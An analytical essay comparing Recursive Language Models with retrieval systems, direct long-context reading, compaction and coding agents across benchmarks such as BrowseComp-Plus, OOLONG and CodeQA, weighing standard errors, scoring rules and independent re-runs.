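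CodeQA's 50 questions are the whole code category of LongBench v2, not a sample from it, so the published scores already show which method scored higher on those questions. The standard error matters for predicting results on other repositories, which is presumably what most readers want from a benchmark. A repeat run could also give a different score on the same questions, because the models' outputs vary between runs.

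The small leads are stronger evidence together than separately. Five of the eight in the table are below 1.3 standard errors, and all five favour the RLM. If the RLM and its best rival were equally good in each of those cases, the chance of all five favouring the RLM would be 1 in 32. The true odds are less clear because both models attempted the same tasks, but it seems more likely than not that the RLM has a real, modest advantage over compaction on these benchmarks. The scores alone can't establish an advantage on each benchmark. The BrowseComp-Plus result with GPT-5 is the only lead over a best rival that is well beyond chance. The next strongest are the two leads on OOLONG-Pairs, a test the researchers wrote themselves.

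## The comparison with retrieval

The RLM's clearest lead is on BrowseComp-Plus, where Zhang and colleagues compared it with one retrieval method, the CodeAct agent with BM25. The agent could read its results and search again, so it is a stronger system than the simplest kind of RAG, which searches once with the user's question and gives the model the results.

With GPT-5, the RLM scored 91.3 and the agent scored 51.0. With Qwen3-Coder, the scores were 44.7 and 12.7. By the same rough calculation as in the last section, both leads are more than 6 standard errors, so chance doesn't plausibly explain either.

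The researchers explain in an appendix that they left the search command out of the other three benchmarks because a retriever is "not usable / helpful" there, since either there is nothing to index or the whole text fits in the context window. This is reasonable for OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs but less convincing for CodeQA, where a repository consists of separate files that a search tool could index, and where the longest input is about 15 times the size of GPT-5's window. A search tool might well have helped the CodeAct agent, which scored only 22.0 on CodeQA.

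Zhang and colleagues ran two more retrieval baselines on BrowseComp-Plus, using 20 of the 150 questions. One was a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting as CodeAct does but cannot run code, so it relied on BM25 searches. The other was closer to simple RAG, with GPT-5 answering from documents that BM25 had picked beforehand. With 1,000 documents, the RLM answered all 20 questions correctly. ReAct also held up reasonably well beyond 100 documents, while GPT-5 with pre-fetched documents did not. The RLM's perfect score is limited evidence, because a method that is right 91.3% of the time would answer all 20 correctly about one time in six.

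Pre-fetching was likely to struggle on these questions because they describe things without naming them, so they share few distinctive words with the documents that answer them. When Chen and colleagues used the full question as a BM25 query over all 100,195 documents, the top five results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents and the top 1,000 contained only 13.7%. An agent that can work out a name and then search for it has a much better chance.

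### The festival question

Zhang and colleagues describe in detail one run on the question about a festival named after a vegetable stew. The 1,000 documents contained 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times GPT-5's context window.

The root model, GPT-5, began by writing a short search function. It searched the documents for nine keywords in 0.16 seconds and printed up to five passages for each keyword, with 400 characters on either side of the match. Some of the keywords, such as "festival" and "beauty pageant", came from the question. Others came from GPT-5's training, including "bagoong", a salty condiment that fits the question's description, and "La Union", the province that contains the town of Agoo.

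One of the passages looked promising, so GPT-5 made a sub-call on the document it came from and got back Maria Dalmacio as the winner. GPT-5 then made two more sub-calls to check the answer. The first gave the year as 2017, confirmed that it was the festival's thirteenth, and identified the pageant as Miss Agoo 2017 and the winner as Maria Camille Dalmacio. The second removed the middle name, because the question required only a first and last name. GPT-5 returned "Maria Dalmacio", which was correct. The checks were fairly light. For example, neither covered the clue that all three winners of another competition came from the same province.

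This run is hard to distinguish from retrieval. A search picked out one document from 1,000, and a model answered from it. The main difference is that GPT-5 wrote the search and chose its terms for this one question, whereas in an ordinary RAG system engineers choose the ranking method and build the index in advance. The search was also cruder than BM25, since it matched exact keywords and didn't rank the results.

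The run seems fairly typical. Zhang and colleagues report that on BrowseComp-Plus, models often use what they already know to narrow the search in code before they make sub-calls. With GPT-5, an RLM that could search the text and print parts of it but not make sub-calls still scored 88.0. BrowseComp-Plus is also mostly a test of finding documents. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, scored 14.58% when Chen and colleagues gave it a BM25 search tool, but 93.49% when they gave it all the correct documents. So the gap between 51.0 and 91.3 largely reflects a difference in how the two systems search.

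It's less clear why the RLM's method worked so much better, since the CodeAct agent could also have searched for "dinengdeng". Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to retrieval agents putting everything they find into their own context window, which then fills up. About 33 complete documents of the festival collection's average length would fill GPT-5's window, whereas an RLM can pass any number of them to sub-calls.

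The two methods also had different instructions. The RLM's told the model to look through the entire text before answering. The CodeAct agent's encouraged it to use Python, warned it about exceeding its context window, and allowed it to answer straightforward factual questions without running any code. More thorough instructions might have raised the agent's score.

Besides helping it choose keywords, GPT-5's own knowledge lets it answer some of the questions without any documents. Chen and colleagues gave ten models the BrowseComp-Plus questions alone. GPT-5 answered 26.18% correctly and OpenAI's o3 answered 19.52%, while none of the other eight exceeded 8%. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have trained these two models on the questions. Such training would help both the retrieval agent and the RLM, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. But GPT-5's result without documents makes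 the base model's score of 0.0 look even less meaningful, because GPT-5 would probably have done much better with no documents than with 1,000 that didn't fit in its context window.

### Stronger retrievers

BM25 is a common baseline, but much better retrievers exist. Embedding search converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and returns the passages closest to the query, so a search for "doctor" can find "physician". A reranker is a slower model that re-scores and reorders the first results. Engineers often combine these with keyword search and tune how the system splits documents and how much text it returns.

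Zhang and colleagues did not test any of this. They gave their agent BM25 because the original BrowseComp-Plus paper had used it. But that paper, from August 2025, reported that GPT-5's score rose from 55.9% to 70.1% when an embedding model, Qwen3-Embed-8B, replaced BM25.

Other teams have submitted higher scores to Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard*, the benchmark's public ranking. By March 2026, the top entry was from the French company LightOn, which used its own retriever, Reason-ModernColBERT. This "late-interaction" model keeps a separate list of numbers for each token instead of one for the whole passage, so it can match finer details. It has 149 million parameters, compared with about 8 billion for Qwen3-Embed-8B. The table compares these results with those from the RLM paper. Every system used GPT-5.

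| System | Documents | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with no documents | 0 | 830 | 26.2 | Chen and colleagues |
| CodeAct with BM25 | 1,000 | 150 | 51.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Search agent with BM25 | 100,195 | 830 | 55.9 | Chen and colleagues |
| Search agent with Qwen3-Embed-8B | 100,195 | 830 | 70.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| Search agent with Mixedbread Search | 100,195 | 830 | 74.1 | Tevatron |
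| Search agent with Reason-ModernColBERT | 100,195 | 830 | 79.5 | LightOn |
| Reason-ModernColBERT with a custom scaffold | 100,195 | 830 | 87.6 | LightOn |
| RLM | 1,000 | 150 | 91.3 | Zhang and colleagues |

The best retrieval score is less than 4 points below the RLM's, even though the retriever searched about a hundred times as many documents. The comparison is only approximate, because the RLM was tested on a sample of 150 of the 830 questions and LightOn has an interest in its own product's score. The leaderboard's judge also gives slightly higher scores. It gives GPT-5 with BM25 57.59, compared with 55.90 from the judge that Chen and colleagues used. None of these differences seems large enough to restore the 40-point lead. It's unclear which system would score higher if both searched the same documents.

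The two BM25 scores in the table are also surprising, because the agent in the RLM paper scored slightly lower than the agent in Chen and colleagues' tests despite apparently having only a hundredth as many documents to search. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, while Zhang and colleagues used medium. Either way, 51.0 looks like a low estimate of what GPT-5 can score with a search tool and 1,000 documents.

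Even Chen and colleagues' agents saw only the first 512 tokens of five documents per search, a limit set to save money. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the documents containing the answer had it in those first 512 tokens. When the researchers let GPT-4.1 open complete documents, its score with Qwen3-Embed-8B rose from 35.42% to 43.61%. LightOn's change of scaffold raised Reason-ModernColBERT's score by a similar 8 points. Details of a retrieval system other than the choice of retriever can therefore make a large difference to its score.

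A good retriever can also make up for a weaker model. According to Tevatron, GPT-5-mini scored 80.00% with the openJiuwen search system, well above GPT-5 with Qwen3-Embed-8B. In May 2026, LightOn reported that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, matched that GPT-5 result when it used a newer version of LightOn's retriever.

Some models, however, are bad at using a search tool. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-Coder, made fewer than one search per question on average and scored 3.49% with BM25. It scored 83.25% when they gave it the correct documents. Qwen3-Coder is a different model, but its score of 12.7 in the RLM paper might have a similar cause.

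### RLMs and retrieval on other benchmarks

*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, University of Washington, September 2026) compared an RLM with a wider range of retrieval systems than the RLM paper did, mainly to test the researchers' own system, R3Con. All the systems below ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time.

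The comparison used two benchmarks, CorpusQA and Loong. Questions in CorpusQA require information from hundreds of documents about education, finance or real estate. Loong uses academic papers, financial reports and legal cases, and its questions are sorted by whether they require locating one fact, comparing several, grouping many items, or following a chain of evidence across documents.

Four of the competing systems are retrieval methods. RAPTOR builds a hierarchy of summaries and searches it, HippoRAG2 and LinearRAG organise the text into graphs, and A-RAG gives an agent several search tools. StructRAG, despite its name, works rather differently, choosing a structure that suits the question, such as a table, and converting the documents into it. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

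| System | CorpusQA | Loong | Locating | Comparing | Clustering | Chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearRAG | 9.4 | 6.0 | 32.5 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A-RAG | 10.3 | 9.6 | 35.0 | 14.6 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| HippoRAG2 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| RAPTOR | 12.1 | 12.1 | 51.3 | 16.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| RLM | 27.4 | 29.0 | 61.1 | 45.2 | 15.3 | 19.7 |
| StructRAG | 50.8 | 23.7 | 44.2 | 30.8 | 12.2 | 24.8 |
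| R3Con | 70.6 | 37.4 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 23.3 | 33.7 |

The RLM scored more than twice as high as any of the four retrieval systems on both benchmarks. This is better evidence for RLMs over retrieval than the BM25 comparison, because these systems are much more modern than BM25. On Loong, the retrieval systems did tolerably well when they had to locate one fact, but they failed almost completely at clustering and chaining. The RLM was ahead in every category, though it also got most of the clustering and chaining questions wrong.

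StructRAG beat the RLM by 23 points on CorpusQA, and R3Con did better still. R3Con summarises every document twice with the question in mind, puts the relevant facts into a suitable structure, and then lets a model explore that structure with code in a REPL. The last step is much like an RLM's, which suggests that organising the documents before exploring them with code works well.

Theologitis and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the novel *Dracula*, asking how many people Dracula killed. In a ship's log, the captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel. A newspaper later reports an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm. HippoRAG2 never connected Dracula with the deaths on the ship, because the crew don't name him. The RLM missed the captain's death, since identifying it requires combining the log and the newspaper report.

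The scores might be quite different with a stronger model, since 3 billion active parameters is very few for the programming and planning that an RLM needs. The retrieval systems may also have been at a disadvantage, because every one that needed embeddings used the same small OpenAI embedding model.

### Why top-ranked passages can't answer a counting question

A retriever returns a number of passages, *k*, that must be set in advance. Suppose a user asks how many of OOLONG's 3,182 lines are questions about a location, and the answer is 530. If *k* is 100, even a perfect retriever gives the model only 100 of the 530. If *k* is 1,000, at least 470 of the retrieved lines are not about a location, and the model has to filter them out. The ideal *k* is 530, but choosing it would require already knowing the answer.

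BM25 also has the problem that a line such as "Where is the Orange Bowl?" does not contain the word "location". An embedding model would probably rank such lines better, but it would still need a cut-off. An engineer could count every line above a certain similarity score, but the system would then be classifying the whole file rather than finding the best matches.

Questions about which of two categories is more common are a little easier, since a random sample of lines might be enough to answer them. But retrieval returns the top-ranked lines rather than a random sample, so a search for location questions will return location questions whether they are common or rare in the file.

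An RLM can avoid the problem by labelling every line before counting. The RLM paper gives no retriever's score on OOLONG, so it does not confirm that retrieval would fail there. The nearest evidence is from Loong's clustering questions, where none of the four retrieval systems scored above 3%.

### Where retrieval still has the advantage

A search index takes work to build, but it can then serve any number of questions. An RLM opens a new session for each question and keeps nothing from the previous one, so it has to search the text again. This matters little for a document that someone will ask about once, but much more for a company's files or a legal archive, where thousands of people may ask questions about the same documents.

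An index also reduces how much the model has to read. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question with Qwen3-Embed-8B. Each search returned five excerpts of up to 512 tokens, so the model read at most about 56,000 tokens of documents per question, out of several hundred million tokens in the collection. Better retrievers reduce the reading further because the agent finds what it needs in fewer searches, and LightOn's best entry averaged 13.

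With 1,000 documents, an index saves hardly any time. In the festival run, the keyword search took 0.16 seconds, while the two checking sub-calls took 6.3 seconds. But scanning takes longer as the collection grows. At the speed of the festival search, scanning all 100,195 documents would take about 16 seconds, and scanning ten billion tokens would take over three minutes, assuming the computer could hold that much text in memory. An index avoids the scan by storing, for example, a list of the documents that contain each word.

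Chen and colleagues tested retrieval at roughly that scale by adding ten billion tokens of web pages to their collection, for a total of 9,771,311 documents. The share of evidence documents in Qwen3-Embed-8B's top five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. BM25's share rose from 1.2% to 2.2%, probably because a larger collection gives a better estimate of how rare each word is. They measured the effect on final answers with only two agents, both weak. With the embedding model, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.36% to 7.11%. Retrieval therefore got somewhat worse on the larger collection but still worked. The longest inputs in the RLM paper's main tests are 11 million tokens, about a thousandth of that size.

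An RLM could also use an index, since its code can call a search tool. The index could narrow a collection of millions of documents to a few thousand, which the RLM could then read closely. Zhang and colleagues did not give the RLM a retriever in any of their main tests, so their scores don't show how well this would work.

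## Reading the whole text directly, and what happens as it grows

The simplest alternative to retrieval or an RLM is to give the whole text to a model whose context window can hold it, which requires no index or scaffold. Zhang and colleagues' main table can't settle the popular claim about million-token windows, because GPT-5's window is 272,000 tokens and Qwen3-Coder's native window is about 262,000. Models with larger windows already existed, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025 and accepts about a million tokens.

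A model with a million-token context window would still have scored 0.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, because those inputs would have been too long for it too. OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs fit in GPT-5's window, so a larger window would not have helped there. The larger window would have mattered mainly on CodeQA, where the model could have read repositories of 272,000 to a million tokens.

A model can handle a text badly even when the text fits in its context window. GPT-5 scored 44.0 on OOLONG with its window about half full, and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs with its window only an eighth full. A larger window would not improve those scores. But a score at one length can't show that length caused the trouble, because GPT-5 might score just as badly on the same questions with a tenth of the text. Testing that requires changing the length while keeping the type of question the same.

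### The length curves

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on S-NIAH, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, both directly and as an RLM. They doubled the input length from 8,192 tokens up to 262,144, which is close to the limit of GPT-5's window. The May version of the paper extends the range to about a million tokens. The longest of those inputs don't fit in GPT-5's window, so there are no direct results to compare with the RLM's at those lengths.

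Within its context window, GPT-5's scores fell as the inputs grew, and they fell faster on more complex tasks. The RLM's scores declined much more slowly and were consistently higher than GPT-5's beyond 16,384 tokens. On S-NIAH, the lead could only be small because strong models find nearly every needle. On OOLONG-Pairs, the lead was already about 58 points at 32,768 tokens, the length used in the main table.

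On the shortest inputs, GPT-5 did slightly better by itself than as an RLM. An RLM can match its base model by sending the whole text to one sub-call and returning the reply, but only if the same model answers the sub-call. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point when they write that an RLM has "strictly more representation capacity", but in their GPT-5 runs GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls, so an RLM that handed over the whole text would get the weaker model's answer. GPT-5 could read the text itself only by printing it, and the scaffold shortens long printouts. The RLM also has more chances to make a mistake, such as a bug in its code or the wrong answer tag.

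The crossover point is a rough estimate. In the first two versions, the researchers tested only two lengths up to 16,384 tokens (about 40 pages of a book), and the next was 32,768, so the curves could cross anywhere in between. The point also depends on the model, since a newer one that loses less accuracy on long inputs would keep its advantage at longer lengths.

### Declines that come from the scoring

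Part of the fall on OOLONG comes from the scoring of counting questions, which penalises the absolute error. If a method's count is always off by a fraction *e* of the true count *n*, then:

score = 0.75^(*e* × *n*)

Doubling the text's length doubles *n*, which squares the score. A method that is always wrong by 1% would therefore fall from a nearly perfect score to nearly zero over the range that Zhang and colleagues tested, without getting any worse at the task.

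In OOLONG-Pairs, the complication is instead the length of the answer. The table shows calculations for both effects. The count uses the average size of one of OOLONG's six categories. The pairs calculation starts from the 131 matching users in the sample run described earlier, on the assumption that their number grows in proportion to the number of lines.

| Input length (tokens) | Lines | Score for a count that is 1% off | Pairs to list |
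|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 200 | 0.91 | 530 |
| 16,384 | 400 | 0.83 | 2,100 |
| 32,768 | 790 | 0.69 | 8,500 |
| 65,536 | 1,600 | 0.47 | 34,000 |
| 131,072 | 3,200 | 0.22 | 137,000 |
| 262,144 | 6,400 | 0.05 | 549,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 25,500 | 0.00 | 8.8 million |

Assuming a constant 1% error is harsh, because labelling mistakes partly cancel out when some lines wrongly enter a category and others wrongly leave it. If the mistakes are random and unbiased, the typical error grows only with the square root of the number of lines. A count that is off by 1 at 8,192 tokens would then be off by about 5.7 at 262,144 tokens, and the score would still drop from 0.75 to 0.20.

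The rule treats every method alike, so the RLM's lead over GPT-5 at a given length is real. But the rule makes the slope of either curve a poor measure of context rot, and it may explain some of the RLM's own decline. Other OOLONG questions don't have this problem. If a question asks which of two categories is more common, random mistakes matter less in a longer text, as long as the categories keep the same proportions.

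F1 doesn't penalise length in this way, since missing a tenth of the users lowers it by about the same amount whether the list has 530 pairs or half a million. But GPT-5 can write at most 128,000 tokens in one reply. At roughly seven tokens a pair, the list for an input of 32,768 tokens would take about 60,000 tokens, which is within the limit, but GPT-5 still scored 0.1. With an input of 131,072 tokens, it could list only about 18,000 of the 137,000 pairs, so its F1 could not exceed 24% even if every pair it listed was correct. Beyond that length, its score depends more on the output limit than on how well it reads the input.

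### Adding documents to a search

BrowseComp-Plus tests length differently, because adding documents leaves the question and the evidence unchanged. In the 20-question test mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of documents to 1,000, where the full RLM scored 100% and the RLM without sub-calls scored 90%. GPT-5 reading the documents directly did clearly worse as their number rose, with or without BM25 to select them.

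Some of GPT-5's decline is again due to overflow, since its context window holds only about 33 documents of typical length. Among collections that fit, the share of useful text falls as the collection grows. A question's six or so evidence documents would make up 60% of a collection of ten but only 20% of a collection of thirty. A model might do worse with thirty because of the distracting material rather than the length itself.

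The gap between 100% and 90% is two questions out of 20, too few to show that sub-calls helped. Because success on this benchmark relies so heavily on keyword search, a nearly flat line is evidence that code can search a very long text, but weaker evidence about how a model performs when it has to understand most of one.

### An independent test up to 4 million tokens

In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (March 2026), Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple covered a wider range of lengths and tasks. They used the same models as the original, with GPT-5-mini again answering GPT-5's sub-calls. They ran OOLONG's trec_coarse questions on inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 50 tasks at each length and about 650 in all. (Their appendix once gives the maximum as 8 million, but 650 tasks make 13 lengths, and doubling from 1,000 reaches 4 million at the thirteenth.) They also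 ran all of LongBench v2, not just the code questions.

Their main purpose was to test their own method, SRLM, which stands for Self-Reflective Program Search for Long Context. SRLM makes eight separate attempts at each question and keeps those that agree with the most common answer. It then ranks the remaining attempts using the model's stated confidence at each step and the total length of its output:

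score = (sum of log(confidence)) × (output length)

The logarithm of a confidence below 100% is negative, so the best score is the one closest to zero. A short attempt in which the model was confident throughout gets that score. As written, the formula should rarely affect the result, because it ranks only attempts that already have the same answer. It could do so only if the vote was tied or if answers that counted as equal differed in detail. Yet Alizadeh and colleagues report that the full combination beats a simple vote, so their program may do something that isn't in the formula.

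For comparison, they re-ran the RLM on three of the original benchmarks. The table shows their scores beside those from the January version of the RLM paper.

| Model | Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | RLM, original | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5 | RLM, re-run | 59.5 | 86.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 | RLM without sub-calls, re-run | 65.2 | 89.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5 | SRLM | 68.9 | 92.4 | 65.5 |
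| GPT-5 | SRLM without sub-calls | 74.1 | 94.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | RLM, original | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | RLM, re-run | 59.8 | 37.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | RLM without sub-calls, re-run | 53.8 | 36.3 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | SRLM | 64.9 | 59.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | SRLM without sub-calls | 59.0 | 50.1 | 45.9 |

The original results hold up fairly well. Five of the six re-run RLM scores are lower, by 2.3 to 7.6 points, and one is higher. A single pass through 50 multiple-choice questions can't produce a score of 59.8, so the new figures are probably averages over repeated runs, which would make them steadier than the originals. The RLM no longer scores highest in every comparison, because its new score of 37.1 with Qwen3-Coder on BrowseComp-Plus is just below the 38.0 that Zhang and colleagues reported for compaction. Nobody re-ran compaction, though, and its score might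 have fallen too.

SRLM did better than the re-run RLM in every case. The "22%" improvement in the paper's abstract is a difference in points, from 37.1 to 59.7, and the relative gain is about 61%. The two methods had the same time budget, as Alizadeh and colleagues say, because SRLM's eight attempts ran in parallel. But eight attempts use far more computation than one, so it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from self-reflection and how much from trying more times.

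#### Inside and beyond the window

On inputs shorter than 131,000 tokens, the RLM often scored below the base model on OOLONG and LongBench v2. The OOLONG results, at least, may still be consistent with the crossover near 16,000 tokens. Five of the seven OOLONG lengths under 131,000 tokens are 16,384 or shorter, and Zhang and colleagues' own results give little reason to expect the RLM to lead at those lengths. An average over all seven could easily favour the base model even if the RLM was ahead at 32,768 and 65,536.

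This explanation works less well for LongBench v2, whose shortest texts have about 8,000 tokens. The type of question probably matters more there. Sub-calls helped most on code repositories and structured data, such as large tables, and less on questions about documents and long dialogue histories. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the original benchmarks being "largely search-oriented", whereas many of the other LongBench v2 questions require connecting evidence from all over a text.

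Like a code repository, OOLONG divides neatly into parts, although "search-oriented" describes it poorly. Dialogue is harder to divide because a remark may depend on something that another speaker said a hundred pages earlier. For this kind of text, reading directly may be the better choice well beyond 16,000 tokens, as long as the text fits comfortably in the window.

From 131,000 tokens upwards, the advantage of both the RLM and SRLM over the base model tended to grow with length. The comparison also becomes less fair, because only two of the six OOLONG lengths in this group, 131,072 and 262,144 tokens, fit in GPT-5's window. At the other four, the base model can't read the whole input, so any method that can is likely to beat it.

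These runs are still the best evidence on a case the main table leaves out, where the text is far longer than the window and the answer depends on nearly all of it. An OOLONG input of 4 million tokens has about 100,000 lines and is 15 times the size of GPT-5's window. However, the scoring rule makes results at that length hard to interpret. An average category would have about 17,000 lines, and a count that was off by just 0.1% would score less than 0.01, so almost all of a method's score has to come from questions that don't ask for a count.

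#### What the test found about recursion

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion "is not the primary driver of performance in RLMs". They cite CodeQA with Qwen3-Coder, where the base model scored 20.0, the RLM without sub-calls scored 53.8, and adding sub-calls raised this only to 59.8.

But the base score of 20.0 includes repositories that didn't fit in the window, so much of the first jump may come from making the text available at all. OOLONG at 131,000 tokens avoids this problem. With Qwen3-Coder, the score rose from 36.0 to 39.1 without sub-calls and to 45.7 with them, so sub-calls accounted for about two thirds of the gain. With GPT-5, it rose from 44.0 to 50.5 without sub-calls and to 53.0 with them, so they accounted for a little over a quarter.

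On the other two benchmarks, CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, Alizadeh and colleagues found that sub-calls lowered GPT-5's scores and raised Qwen3-Coder's. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite for both models on both benchmarks. Most likely, sub-calls make little difference on these benchmarks, and chance or small differences in the set-up determined whether scores rose or fell. On OOLONG, where a model has to judge the meaning of thousands of lines, both groups found that sub-calls helped both models.

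### A small model at a million tokens

The May version of the RLM paper also compares an RLM with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a million-token window. Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, to work as an RLM on a test called MRCRv2, and ran both models on inputs of up to a million tokens.

In multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR), the input is a long artificial conversation in which a user requests many short pieces of writing, and several of the requests are nearly identical. The model might have to reproduce the third of eight poems about the same animal. The near-identical requests are the "needles", and more needles make it easier to pick the wrong one.

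The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well as the model attempts tasks. Training ran for 150 steps on conversations of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two needles each. At the start and after every 50 steps, the researchers tested the model on conversations with eight needles and 512,000 to a million tokens, about 16 times as long as those in training.

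An ordinary model may not work well on input lengths it wasn't trained on. The problem is milder for an RLM, since the root model receives almost the same input whether the conversation is 64,000 tokens long or a million. If it learns to write a program that finds every matching request and picks the third, that program works equally well at both lengths. Each run had at most 20 rounds of up to 4,096 tokens, so the root model could not have read through the longest conversations itself.

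MRCRv2 suits a method that can search text with code, because a program can find the requests by their wording and copy the reply exactly. The small model had also been trained on this task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro is a general-purpose model. A high score for the small model would be good evidence that training on short examples can teach an RLM to handle long inputs. It would not show that the model would do as well on tasks it wasn't trained on, or that Gemini generally uses its window poorly.

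A more direct test of the popular claim would give a model with a million-token window the same OOLONG input of several hundred thousand tokens twice, once to read directly and once to process as an RLM. Any difference in results would come from the method, because the model, its training and its window would be the same. The length experiments with GPT-5 have this design, but GPT-5's window limits them to about a quarter of a million tokens.

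### How far beyond the window

Results at a million tokens or more come from several kinds of task. The results from the RLM paper and the Apple test are below.

| Test | Longest input (tokens) | Root model | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 11 million | GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder | Several documents |
| CodeQA | 4.2 million | GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder | A few files |
| Length experiment, May version | About 1 million | GPT-5 | One sentence, nearly every line, or pairs of lines |
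| MRCRv2, May version | 1 million | A trained 4-billion-parameter model | One reply among several similar ones |
| OOLONG, Alizadeh and colleagues | 4 million | GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder | Nearly every line |
| LongBench v2, Alizadeh and colleagues | About 4 million | GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder | Varies by category |

BrowseComp-Plus is the only one of these benchmarks where every input exceeds a million tokens, but a search can discard most of that text. For tasks that need nearly every line, the evidence covers inputs only up to 4 million tokens.

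According to the RLM paper's abstract, RLMs can handle inputs up to a hundred times longer than a model's context window. For GPT-5, that would be 27.2 million tokens, well over twice the longest input in the table. The May version keeps the phrase "up to two orders of magnitude" in its abstract but elsewhere uses "more than an order of magnitude", which fits the GPT-5 results better.

Longer inputs have since appeared in commercial work. *Post-Training RLM Agents for M&A Diligence*, by the legal AI company Harvey (not the eWeek writer), describes a system for the document checks that lawyers carry out before one company buys another. A single task can involve up to 80 million tokens, 80 times a million-token window. The system loads all the documents into a Python REPL, and a root agent sends limited pieces of the review to sub-agents with their own context windows. Harvey reports that this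 raised the share of grading criteria met by an average of 39.1 points across seven models.

The gain is large, and the task is closer to real work than labelling trivia questions, but the company tested its own system. No current model could read 80 million tokens directly, so there is no direct-reading baseline at that size. The 39.1 points are an average over the models and tasks, not a result for the largest collections.

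## Compaction and coding agents as rivals

Compaction was the RLM's closest rival in the January table, with the best score among the other methods in six of the eight cases. In May, Zhang and colleagues added two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenCode, which were harder to beat. OpenCode with GPT-5 scored slightly higher than the standard RLM (recursion depth 1) on two of the four benchmarks.

### How the compaction agent worked

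Zhang and colleagues' compaction agent adds documents to its context until the window is full. It then summarises the contents and continues with the summary and the next documents. It splits any document longer than the window. In the GPT-5 runs, GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries and GPT-5 gave only the final answer, because the researchers found it too expensive to compact millions of tokens with GPT-5.

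This procedure suits BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent scored 70.5. Each question depends on about six documents out of 1,000, so a good summary can leave out nearly everything else. The main risk is dropping a clue before its relevance becomes clear. In the festival question, for example, a document about the town of Agoo looks unimportant until the reader connects the town with the stew.

A clue from an early document also has to survive every later summary, and these inputs could take dozens of rounds of summarization. If, for example, each round kept the clue 99% of the time, it would survive 30 rounds only 74% of the time.

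The compaction agent may also have scored lower because of its summariser. It used GPT-5-nano to process most of the input, whereas the RLM's sub-calls went to the stronger GPT-5-mini. This difference could explain some of the RLM's 20.8-point lead on BrowseComp-Plus.

On OOLONG-Pairs, the compaction agent scored 0.1, the same as GPT-5 by itself. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the agent's score, because the input fills only an eighth of GPT-5's window, so the agent had no reason to summarise anything. Zhang and colleagues object to compaction more generally because it assumes "*some* details that appear early in the prompt can safely be forgotten", which is a bad assumption when every line may matter.

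According to *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark for agents that maintain software over time, Claude Code compacts its context when the window is about 80% full, and OpenAI's Codex CLI does so at about 90%. If Zhang and colleagues' agent worked similarly, it would not have summarised the OOLONG inputs, which fill only half of the window. The costs also suggest that it did not. An OOLONG task cost $0.13 with the compaction agent and $0.14 with GPT-5 alone, but the compaction run should have cost far less if the much cheaper GPT-5-nano had condensed the text first.

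With GPT-5, the compaction scores on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs look like a second run of the base model, so only CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus tested compaction. Qwen3-Coder may have been different, since its compaction run on OOLONG cost more than twice as much as the base model's and scored 8 points higher.

### Coding agents with the text in a file

A coding agent is a model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It is usually used to write software, but the same tools work on any text. OpenCode is open source and works with many models, so Zhang and colleagues ran it on both GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder. Anthropic designs Claude Code around its own models, so they ran it on Claude Opus 4.1, which was released at about the same time as GPT-5.

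The researchers tested each agent with the text in its prompt and again with the text in a file. As before, an asterisk means at least some inputs were too long.

| Model | Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenCode, text in prompt | 18.0* | 0.0* | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenCode, text in file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | RLM | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
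| Qwen3-Coder | OpenCode, text in prompt | 12.0* | 0.0* | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OpenCode, text in file | 40.0 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | RLM | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code, text in prompt | 12.0* | 0.0* | 40.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code, text in file | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |

When the text was in the prompt, the agents did badly on BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA because many inputs did not fit in the context window, as was also true for the base models. Even on OOLONG, where the text does fit, OpenCode with GPT-5 scored 12 points lower than GPT-5 alone.

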